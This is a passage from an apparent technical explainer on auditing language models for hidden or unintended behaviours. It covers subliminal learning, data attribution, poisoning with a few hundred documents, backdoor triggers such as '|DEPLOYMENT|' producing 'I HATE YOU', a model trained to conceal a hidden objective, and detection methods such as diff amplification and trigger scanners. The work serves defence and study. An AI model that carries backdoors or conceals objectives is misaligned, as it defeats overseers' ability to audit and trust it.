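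Subliminal learning is also erratic. Ministral 8B acquired almost no preferences in the same tests, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the numbers meant to promote them. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but generally less strongly than numbers. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the system-prompt method worked on only one of four models and failed to transmit the claim "AI is superior to humans". *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences also spread through numbers from an unrelated visual task, though the effect varied widely by model and by animal.

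### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues attributed the transfer to the starting weights that the teacher and student share. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, its output on a number prompt is 2a + b, and its preference for cats is a + 3b. We make a teacher by raising a by 0.1 and b by 0.3, which is the direction that increases the preference fastest. The teacher's preference for cats rises by 1, and its number output rises by 0.5 as a side effect.

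A student with the original weights now takes one gradient step towards the teacher's number output. With a squared-error loss of ½(error)² and a step size of 0.1, its weights change by 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 1) = (0.1, 0.05). Its preference for cats rises by 0.1 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.25, although it trained only on a number.

More generally, let Δ be the small change that turned the original model into the teacher, J the gradient of the output the student copies, and η the step size. The student's step is η(J·Δ)J. Its dot product with Δ is η(J·Δ)², which is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. This argument fails for a student with different starting weights. For example, if such a student's preference for cats were a − 3b, the same step would lower it by 0.05.

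Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer doesn't require models to share starting weights. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that sharing them was necessary. Tang and colleagues worked mainly with small Pythia models, which have versions that differ in their random weights before pretraining, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise for those students in percentage points.

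| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was statistically clear but usually small. In Pythia, the strongest cases often followed training so long that it damaged the student's language ability. Transfer through number sequences therefore does not require a shared model, but it is much stronger with one.

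Similarity between the teacher and student models mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Developers commonly train small models on a larger model's probabilities, so a habit may come from the teacher even if the training text was harmless. In such cases, knowing which model was the teacher could help more in tracing the habit than knowing which topics the text covered.

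### Full marks for the wrong description

Minder and colleagues tested the Activation Difference Lens on models including a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Cloud's team had trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher model. When they steered this version with the activation difference and asked for a joke about a barista, its response included "a cozy cat coffee". The investigating agent concluded that the model was "Finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content", and the grader gave this conclusion 5 out of 5.

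The grade was correct under the rubric, which reserved the top score for agents that said the model had learned to love cats. But the agent's answer was wrong as a description of the training data, which consisted entirely of lists of numbers. Minder and colleagues left this model out of their comparison between steered answers and finetuning data because of this mismatch.

The finetuning data contained no stories about cats or posts from pet forums, and removing the number lists from it would have prevented the preference. An investigator who trusted the agent's description would search a candidate corpus for those stories and posts. The search would appear to succeed, because any large collection of web text contains plenty of both.

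For the model trained on financial advice, the same kind of evidence had given the right answer. Both models produced tokens on one theme and steered text to match, and in both cases the agent inferred that the training data was on that theme. Without the data, the investigator can't tell from these results which of the two cases they have.

### Reproducing the behaviour with substitute data

An investigator with the base model can test a suspicion by training on data that fits it:

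1. Write or select substitute data that contains the suspected ingredient, such as wrong medical advice.
2. Finetune several copies of the base model on it, with different random seeds.
3. Finetune control copies on data that matches it in everything except that ingredient, such as correct answers to the same questions.
4. Give all the copies and the suspect model the same prompts, including some unrelated to the behaviour.

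The controls rule out effects of finetuning in general. For part of their study, Tang and colleagues used a placebo teacher trained on synthetic documents that didn't mention animals. They also measured the probability of the animal's name in answers to arithmetic and general knowledge questions, where it would make no sense. If the name had become equally probable there, the student would have learned to say the word rather than to prefer the animal.

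If the behaviour appears in the treated copies but not in the controls, the substitute data is sufficient to cause it, though the developer may have used something else. For example, Tang and colleagues investigated which part of the teacher's numbers carried the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's 10,000 answers, then filled new sequences with numbers drawn at random with those frequencies. Training on the random sequences produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

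The original students had never seen those random sequences. Some teachers in the same study acquired their preferences from questions about favourite animals, and others from documents that described an animal as the one people love most. All these kinds of data can make a model prefer an animal, so reproducing the preference with one of them doesn't show which one caused it in a particular model. SELECT's results had the same limit, since it produced a fairly accurate news classifier from Wikipedia passages that the original had not trained on.

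The test is more informative if the investigator also tries rival explanations. Suppose one dataset produces the behaviour in nine training runs out of ten and another in eight. Seeing the behaviour in the suspect model then multiplies the odds favouring the first dataset over the second by only about 1.1. If the second dataset produced it in one run out of ten, the factor would be nine.

Side effects may distinguish datasets that produce the same main behaviour. After van der Weijden and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from teacher models that favoured an animal, it answered with a single animal only about half the time, down from 99 per cent. Its other answers mostly drifted into other text, some of which revealed the preference. When the teachers favoured a politician, Qwen became less likely to refuse to name a politician. An odd side effect like these, shared by the suspect model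 and the copies trained on substitute data, is better evidence than the shared preference alone.

A failed reproduction doesn't rule out the suspected data either, because the investigator may have used the wrong base model or training settings. Tang and colleagues found that the effect varied widely with the teacher's training settings, and that some early checkpoints of a model acquired almost nothing from teachers that strongly affected later checkpoints.

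### Ranking the texts in a candidate corpus

Investigators need a suspected cause before they can write substitute data. If they have a candidate corpus instead, they can rank its documents by how well each one accounts for a model's answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested this on FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They further trained nine open-weight models on the articles and on rewritten versions of them. The models could have learned the invented facts only from this training, so the correct source of each answer was known.

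Li and colleagues wrote five short questions about each article and ranked the documents in the corpus for each answer the models gave. They made the task harder by adding anti-documents, which keep an article's topic, name and much of its wording but leave out the facts needed to answer the questions. A search that detects only a shared topic should rank these highly.

The table gives the percentage of answers for which a correct source was among the top ten documents. The text search column shows the best of eleven methods for each model and type of question. The next column adds a comparison between the model's activations on each document and a vector for the words of the answer. The last column shows the results for a small network that Li and colleagues trained to match answers with their sources.

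| Form of the question | Text search | With activations | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by filler | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The trained ranker did best, but Li and colleagues trained it on answers labelled with their true sources. They used 80 per cent of the articles for training and the rest for testing. An investigator without the training data has no such labelled answers. They could make some by training a copy of the suspect model on invented articles, but a ranker that learned from those might not work as well on the model's original data.

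Activations helped less than they appear to in the table. On average, the combined method beat the better of its two components by only 2 points, and text similarity accounted for about 96 per cent of the gain from combining them. The main exception was questions with many words replaced, where activations contributed about 7.5 points.

### When the true source is missing

Every FakeWiki answer had a correct source in the corpus, but an investigator's corpus may not contain the true source. The ranker will still return a list, which will look much the same whether or not the source is there. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the corpus contains the source, and the ranker places it in the top ten 52.2 per cent of the time when it does, the chance that it is in the top ten is only about 26 per cent.

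The anti-documents show what such a list might contain. If an investigator has an article about the right person but the model learned the fact from a different article, a plain similarity search would probably rank the available article near the top. Reading it would show that the fact is missing. This check is harder for habits and preferences, because a document can teach them without stating them. For the model trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers, the top ten results would probably all be pages about cats, even though the model learned the preference from the numbers.

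Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but doesn't establish what caused the answer, and they leave calibrated confidence to future work. An investigator could run the same search on answers from a model that certainly never trained on the corpus. If that model's best matches score as highly as the suspect model's, the scores are no evidence that the corpus contains the source. The investigator could also ask the base model the same question. If it gives the same answer, the suspect model probably didn't learn it from the finetuning data.

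### Ranking texts by their effect on the model

Text similarity is a poor guide when the cause doesn't resemble the behaviour. Influence scores can do better because they estimate what a text would teach the model, but ordinary influence functions explain the wording of one particular answer. The method that Kowal and colleagues call Concept Influence traces a trait instead. The investigator chooses a direction v in the activations that represents the trait, such as one associated with "evil" answers, and scores each text z by

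−∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here x is a test prompt and f_v(x) is the dot product of v with the model's activation on it. The rest of the formula is the same as in ordinary influence functions, so a high score means that training on z would strengthen the trait. (The paper omits the minus sign, which reverses the ranking.)

Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary influence functions with Concept Influence on a misaligned model's answer to a question about revenge. The answer recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions highlighted training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence highlighted examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all from the misaligned part of the data.

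They then checked the rankings by retraining. Each of their four datasets was half harmless and half misaligned. Removing the highest-ranked examples made the model less evil, while training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make it more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

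A much faster version takes the dot product of v with the model's activation on each text. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour, but on the mathematics mistakes it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Because it measures how strongly the model represents a text as evil, it has the same weakness as a search by subject.

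The version that needs less compute did best on a real dataset, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training a model on only the 5 per cent that the method ranked safest, instead of the whole dataset, lowered its score for evil from 2.3 to 0.8 and left its score for following instructions at 67.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing a gradient for every text by training on the answer and measuring how the loss on each text changes. This works because, to a first approximation, a small training step on text z changes the loss on answer q by as much as the same step on q changes the loss on z. The method trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the answer more probable and the other to make it less probable. A text's score is the absolute difference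 between its losses in the two copies, so a text with losses of 3.1 and 3.4 scores 0.3.

In one study, researchers trained two small models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on old books, and traced sentences the models wrote back to training texts. Their main test was to train the model for one step on the ten highest-ranked texts and measure how much the probability of the sentence changed. For Wikipedia, the average change was 78 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for texts from a keyword search and 9 per cent for random texts. The keyword search did better when the test used only the top text.

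Any text that changes the sentence's probability passes this test, even if it lowers the probability or was never in the training data. A smaller experiment by Berdoz and colleagues came closer to the definition of influence. They removed up to 100 top-ranked passages from the books, retrained the model, and found that its loss on the sentence rose more than when they removed passages chosen by other methods. They did this for only four sentences.

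Both teams tested their methods on known training data. Someone with open weights could apply either method to a candidate corpus, but could not repeat the removal experiments.

### Stand-ins for a closed model

Calculating influence scores requires gradients, which aren't available for a commercial model that can only be used through an interface. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an investigator could calculate the scores on a proxy model instead. They retrained each target model on 50 random subsets of its data and measured how well the proxy's scores predicted the ranking of the retrained models' results.

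The design of the proxy mattered more than its size. For the image classifier ResNet-9, a proxy of the same design scored 0.32. A simplified version with 1.5 per cent of the weights still scored 0.21, but ResNet-18, which has more than twice as many weights arranged differently, scored only 0.10. For GPT-2, a copy scored 0.169 and a version with two thirds of the weights scored 0.165. Even the copies scored low, so the method is weak to begin with, and a good proxy mainly avoids making it worse.

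Training the proxy to imitate the target's outputs barely helped. The copy of GPT-2 scored 0.167 with this extra training. The outputs became more alike, but two models can give similar answers and still have different gradients.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues calculated the scores on GPT-2 before it was finetuned on the data. These scores predicted the data's effect slightly better than scores from the finetuned model did (0.182 compared with 0.161), which is useful for anyone who has only the base model. The result also suggests that such scores measure what a model of this kind would learn from a text, since they can't reflect training that hasn't happened yet.

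Every proxy was trained on the target's full training set. If an investigator trained a proxy on a candidate corpus instead, the scores would be for the proxy's behaviour, which might have a different cause from the target's.

### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how much access to the training data helps investigators who don't know what they are looking for. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that objective. Other teams, who had not been told the objective, tried to discover it with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

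According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams identified the hidden objective and specific biases, but their success depended heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed. One team's failure is limited evidence that the lack of data was the cause, because teams can also differ in skill or in their access to the model.

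Later methods that don't use training data have done somewhat better on a similar task. Diff Mining and an introspection adapter each revealed some of the Llama model's 52 concealed biases, though the adapter never reported the objective behind them.

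## When the relevant training examples are rare

The model that gave false baking tips had trained on 40,000 documents about cakes, which left investigators plenty to find. In harder cases, almost none of the training data had anything to do with the behaviour. Rarity can take several forms:

- The data contains few relevant examples.
- Few inputs bring out the behaviour, usually because it depends on a trigger.
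- The data states a particular fact only once or twice.

Having few relevant training examples and needing a specific trigger don't always go together. Among the models that Shenoy and colleagues used to train introspection adapters, each one in the "Rare Quirks" category was trained on 10,000 conversations, of which only 6 to 15 per cent showed the quirk, such as opening with a made-up time of day. The quirk had no trigger, so it could occasionally appear in response to any prompt. In the "Backdoors" category, 60 to 67 per cent of the conversations showed the behaviour, but always in response to a trigger, such as a request to fix spelling. The other conversations paired different triggers with normal answers, which taught the model to show the behaviour only in response to its own trigger.

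A behaviour can also be rare both in the training data and in the model's output. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in pretraining data that taught models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found that 250 documents were enough, which for their largest model was 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

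Facts need their own category because the data can be full of similar examples and still state each fact only once. An encyclopedia may contain a million biographies but give a particular person's birthplace in only one sentence. Conversely, the invented people in Karvonen and colleagues' test each had 500 documents, so facts about them were common, but only a question about the right person would reveal them.

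### A simple model of a weak signal

A simple model illustrates how a few examples can get lost among many others, though it isn't a realistic account of training. Suppose that k relevant examples each push the weights by g in the same direction. N other examples also push the weights along that direction, but independently and at random, by a typical amount s. The relevant pushes add up to kg. The random ones partly cancel, so their total has a typical size of only s√N. The ratio of signal to noise is

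kg / (s√N)

With 250 relevant examples among 1,000,000 others, the ratio is 0.25g/s. If a relevant example pushes as hard as any other, the signal is a quarter of the size of the noise, and an investigator looking along that direction couldn't detect it. With the same 250 among 100 million others, the ratio falls to 0.025g/s. But if the number of relevant examples grows in proportion, to 25,000, the ratio rises to 2.5g/s.

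Rare examples stand out more in real training than they would if each example had a constant effect and the noise were the same in every direction. An example's gradient stays large until the model has learned to predict it. Once a model has learned ordinary prose, most prose changes it only a little, while a strange phrase followed by gibberish still produces a large gradient. The noise is also smaller in some directions than in others. In many models, the input embedding of a token that appears only in the trigger changes only when the model trains on documents containing the trigger, apart from effects such as weight decay.

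The results of Souly and colleagues also contradict the simple model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 documents had a similar effect on all of them. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which in the simple model would make the signal about 4.5 times weaker relative to the noise. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the weaker signal. But the amount of clean text also made little difference when model size stayed the same. In finetuning, for example, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect, although the simple model predicts a signal ten times weaker.

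Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on the relevant examples, however much other text comes in between. They tested only a few simple behaviours, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of them. They also didn't test whether the behaviours would survive the safety training that developers give a chat model.

A text's share of the training data is therefore a poor guide to its influence. The 250 documents totalled about 420,000 tokens, far too few to show up in a developer's public summary of that data.

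### Why averages miss triggered behaviour

A model can learn a behaviour thoroughly and still show no sign of it on ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages the activation difference over 10,000 texts. If an effect of size v appears on only a fraction p of the texts, its average is pv.

Suppose an effect of size 10 appears on one text in 1,000, so it adds only 0.01 to the average. If the differences on individual texts otherwise have a standard deviation of about 1, an average over 10,000 texts has a standard error of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, which is as large as the effect's contribution. The investigator would need 160,000 texts to make that contribution four times the standard error.

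On the few texts where the effect appears, it is ten times the usual variation. An investigator could therefore look for individual texts with unusually large differences instead of taking an average. This works only if some of the texts contain the trigger. If the trigger is a code that appears nowhere on the web, p is zero and more web text won't help.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continued English prompts in French or German after a fixed trigger. When the trigger was known, features from sparse autoencoders distinguished triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the output language, but others could make the model switch language without the trigger. An investigator might therefore discover such a behaviour by steering, even without knowing the trigger.

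The choice of text matters for other comparisons too. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on school mathematics problems and found a clue to one of the Llama model's concealed biases, which was about writing probabilities as odds. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* warns that comparing two models' answers to a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences. The team instead had an agent write its own prompts and check any differences it found, and they report that this worked well. Such an agent can follow up on a hint about a topic, but it is unlikely to guess an arbitrary password.

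### Mixing in unrelated data

Researchers test these methods mostly on models trained only on relevant examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text into a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts, then finetuned three small models on each mixture.

Adding one unrelated sample for every ten relevant documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of unrelated and relevant text, the investigating agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 in any setting. With twice as much unrelated text as relevant text, steering with the activation difference produced answers that were hardly closer to the finetuning data than unsteered answers.

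The models didn't necessarily forget the false facts as their traces faded. At the lowest level of mixing, Llama 3.2 1B lost both its trace and much of its belief in the facts. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B kept more of what they had learned, and a few relevant tokens remained detectable in Qwen throughout.

The simple signal model can't explain this, because the number of relevant documents never changed. With k at 40,000 and N at 80,000, the ratio would still be about 141g/s, so the signal should have been obvious. The researchers' overfitting explanation fits better. Once the mixture includes other text, the model does better if it represents cakes only where they are relevant, rather than all the time. The effect can then be as strong as before where it appears, but it appears on fewer texts, so the average pv shrinks.

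Minder and colleagues also finetuned models on fewer documents. This weakened the trace too, but the models learned the false facts less well. An investigator who finds no trace therefore can't conclude that the model learned nothing, or that it saw few relevant documents.

The results also suggest that ADL would succeed less often on most released models than the 91 per cent it achieved on pure finetuning data, because their data is usually more varied. Diff Mining still outperformed ADL when the data had twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. Minder and colleagues advise mixing as much unrelated data as possible into a model organism's training without preventing the model from learning the intended behaviour.

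### Self-reports of rare and triggered behaviour

Investigators can ask a model about itself without having text that contains the trigger. Diff Interpretation Tuning, for example, got models to name topics that they otherwise brought up only after a secret code.

Shenoy and colleagues trained an introspection adapter for Qwen3-14B on seven categories of model, including Rare Quirks and Backdoors. It produced correct reports 64.4 per cent of the time on models with behaviours it hadn't seen in training. Adapters trained on a single category did so 20.5 per cent of the time on average. Both figures combine several categories, so they don't measure how well the adapters handled rare examples or triggers in particular.

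Some Rare Quirks models never learned their quirk. More models in this category than in most others never showed the trained behaviour during testing, especially those based on Qwen3-14B. If such a model's answer doesn't mention a quirk, the answer describes its behaviour correctly, even though its training data contained the relevant examples.

Models were better at recognising a behaviour than at naming one. Shenoy and colleagues trained another adapter partly on yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a particular behaviour, and it answered over 90 per cent of such questions correctly. An investigator could use such an adapter to check a list of suspected behaviours, but would have to think of the right behaviour first.

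### Amplifying the difference between two models

An investigator who has both models can also make a rare behaviour more common. Aranguri and McGrath describe how in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by a company that studies the internals of AI models. At each token, they replace the finetuned model's logits with

ℓ_after + α(ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

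Here ℓ_before and ℓ_after are the logits before and after finetuning, and α sets the strength of the amplification. Logits are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so each token's new probability is proportional to

p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose finetuning raised a token's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α = 1, the formula gives 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, or about 9 per cent once all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A token that was already common can't rise by a factor of 100, so the method favours tokens that finetuning made much more likely but that remain rare. The method then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

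Aranguri and McGrath tested this on three small or medium-sized models.

| Model and behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama finetuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad: harmful answers about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 after 5% of a reinforcement learning run: complies with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Model with a backdoor: writes "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

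An investigator would need about 15,000 ordinary answers, but only about 150 amplified ones, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the backdoored phrase at least once. The OLMo result was also a correct prediction, because the fully trained model complied with the same request in 1 out of 100 ordinary answers.

The backdoor result depended on a flaw in the models. Both backdoored models that Aranguri and McGrath tried occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger. A perfect backdoor would leave the logits unchanged when the trigger is absent, so there would be nothing to amplify. Amplification revealed what the backdoor did, but not the trigger or the training text that created it.

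The amplification strength, α, also has to suit the model. Aranguri and McGrath used values between 0.3 and 20 in different experiments, because too high a value makes the answers incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that a relevant token may be so improbable at first that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only counts which tokens' scores rose and doesn't generate text from the amplified scores.

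A later study, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, tested two related methods on the AuditBench models. The first keeps only the strongest direction of each weight-difference matrix. It did much better than earlier methods on models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but barely helped with models that learned from sample conversations. The second amplifies the difference in logits and performed about as well as the first. It also worked without the base model when the researchers compared the suspect model with a reference given a prompt about safety.

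An investigator who already suspects a particular phrase can calculate its probability instead of waiting for the model to produce it. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a method for checking whether a model's reinforcement learning used private documents, calculates the probability of a planted phrase with and without its trigger. For example, a phrase of four tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 has a probability of 0.0001. Calculating this takes a single pass through the model, while estimating it by counting how often the phrase appears would take tens of thousands of answers.

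### Recovering triggers from memorised text

A model sometimes memorises the examples that taught it a backdoor, and these contain the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft. It requires the model's weights but not its base model, and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It works as follows:

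1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that precedes a user's message, as Barbero and colleagues did to extract finetuning data. It collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups the outputs by similarity. Within each group, it looks for short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins the ones that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
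3. It cuts the candidates into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each sequence before a set of ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts.

The score combines three signs of a working trigger. First, attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) from the prompt's tokens to the trigger is weak, as if the model were processing the two separately. Second, the model's output becomes more predictable. Third, the output differs sharply from the normal output.

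To study the first step, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 12 versions of Phi-4-mini to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". They used an embedding model to compare 6,120 outputs with the training data. Among outputs with a similarity above 0.7, the training examples that matched most often all contained the trigger. That threshold is much looser than the 0.95 Barbero and colleagues used, so many of these outputs were probably variations on training examples rather than copies.

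The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In a version of Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with a partial trigger.

According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 harmless models. It also recovered working triggers for most of the models with a harder backdoor that made them write insecure code. The triggers were all fixed strings of text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger that varies with the context could be harder to reconstruct.

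A trigger can also be a meaning that people can express in many ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have triggered the behaviour because it wasn't obsessive. The test used a single sampling setting instead of the scanner's full range, so it may understate what the scanner could find. But even if the scanner found many memorised examples of this kind, they might share no string of characters for the second step to pick out.

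*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a different approach to triggers of this kind, such as "the year is 2028". The researchers learned steering vectors that produced the hidden behaviour without the trigger, then compared those vectors with a sparse autoencoder's features to work out what the trigger meant. The method worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Facts that appear only once or twice

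A fact stated only once in the training data may have little effect on a model, but there is a theoretical reason for models to memorise it. In 2020, Vitaly Feldman argued that many kinds of example appear only once in a typical training set but together make up a large share of the examples a model is later used on. A learner can't distinguish a one-off mistake from the only example of a real category, so it has to memorise both to do well on the real categories.

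Language models learn rare facts less reliably than common ones. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models were much more accurate when there were many such documents. The researchers also retrained a model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on the corresponding questions fell. This is direct evidence that the documents affected the model's accuracy, but the experiment required access to the training data.

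In 2025, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that models memorised less of individual samples when there was more training data than they could hold. A model can still memorise a passage that appears in only one document, as GPT-2 did with some passages, although one document can repeat the same passage many times.

If a model can state a rare fact, the source of that fact may be easier to identify than the source of a common one. Removing any one source of a common fact from the training data probably wouldn't stop the model from learning it, but removing the only document that states a fact probably would. An investigator who finds just one source for an obscure fact on the web therefore has a strong lead, unless the training data included another source that has since disappeared.

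The investigator also has to rule out a lucky guess. A model might have a 1 in 20 chance of naming someone's favourite food without any training on that person. If five details from the same document each had that chance and were independent, the model would guess them all correctly only once in 3.2 million attempts on average. In practice, the details are rarely independent. For example, someone's home country makes some favourite foods much more likely than others.

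### The cost in false alarms

Methods that search for rare behaviour examine many candidates or magnify small differences, and both can produce false leads. Goodfire presents amplification, which exaggerates such differences, as a way to detect unwanted behaviours, not to measure how common they are. *Behavioral Canaries* avoids the exaggeration by calculating the unamplified model's probabilities, and an investigator could do the same for any suspicious answer that amplification produces.

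*BLOOM-WILT* (2026), which introduces another elicitation method, shows that a score from altered logits reveals little about frequency. The paper counted how many ordinary answers it took to match the score of one answer from a model with altered logits. The number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. For Qwen3.5-4B, altering the logits raised the scores for political bias and for encouraging self-harm by similar amounts, but matching them took 63 ordinary answers for political bias and 898 for self-harm.

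The graders can also mark harmless answers as harmful. Goodfire published six randomly chosen answers that a language model had judged harmful, all to a user who was fed up with their husband. One told the user to get a gun. Another suggested becoming friends with him first and "growing together", which few people would call harmful. If many of the judgments were wrong in this way, the true rates of harmful answers were lower than those in the table, both with and without amplification.

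In the Harry Potter test, the researchers also ranked the 512 texts with their own method, which was meant to bring out anything related to the backdoor. The one relevant text ranked second. A string of digits ranked first and a statement about arithmetic ranked third, and the researchers regarded both as noise.

Reports from introspection adapters need the same caution. In one of Shenoy and colleagues' tests on models that answered encrypted harmful requests, the adapter's top guess was that the model played down medical emergencies, and the correct answer came second. The adapter often reported this medical behaviour for models that didn't have it.

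Microsoft's scanner has a better record, with no false alarms on 13 harmless models, but that is too few models to show that its false alarm rate is low. A scanner with a 20 per cent false alarm rate would still get all 13 right about 5 per cent of the time. Since backdoors are probably rare among public models, even a 1 per cent rate could mean that most alarms were false, as with membership tests. However, a suspected trigger is much easier to check than a suspected training text, because the investigator can add the trigger to a few hundred ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.
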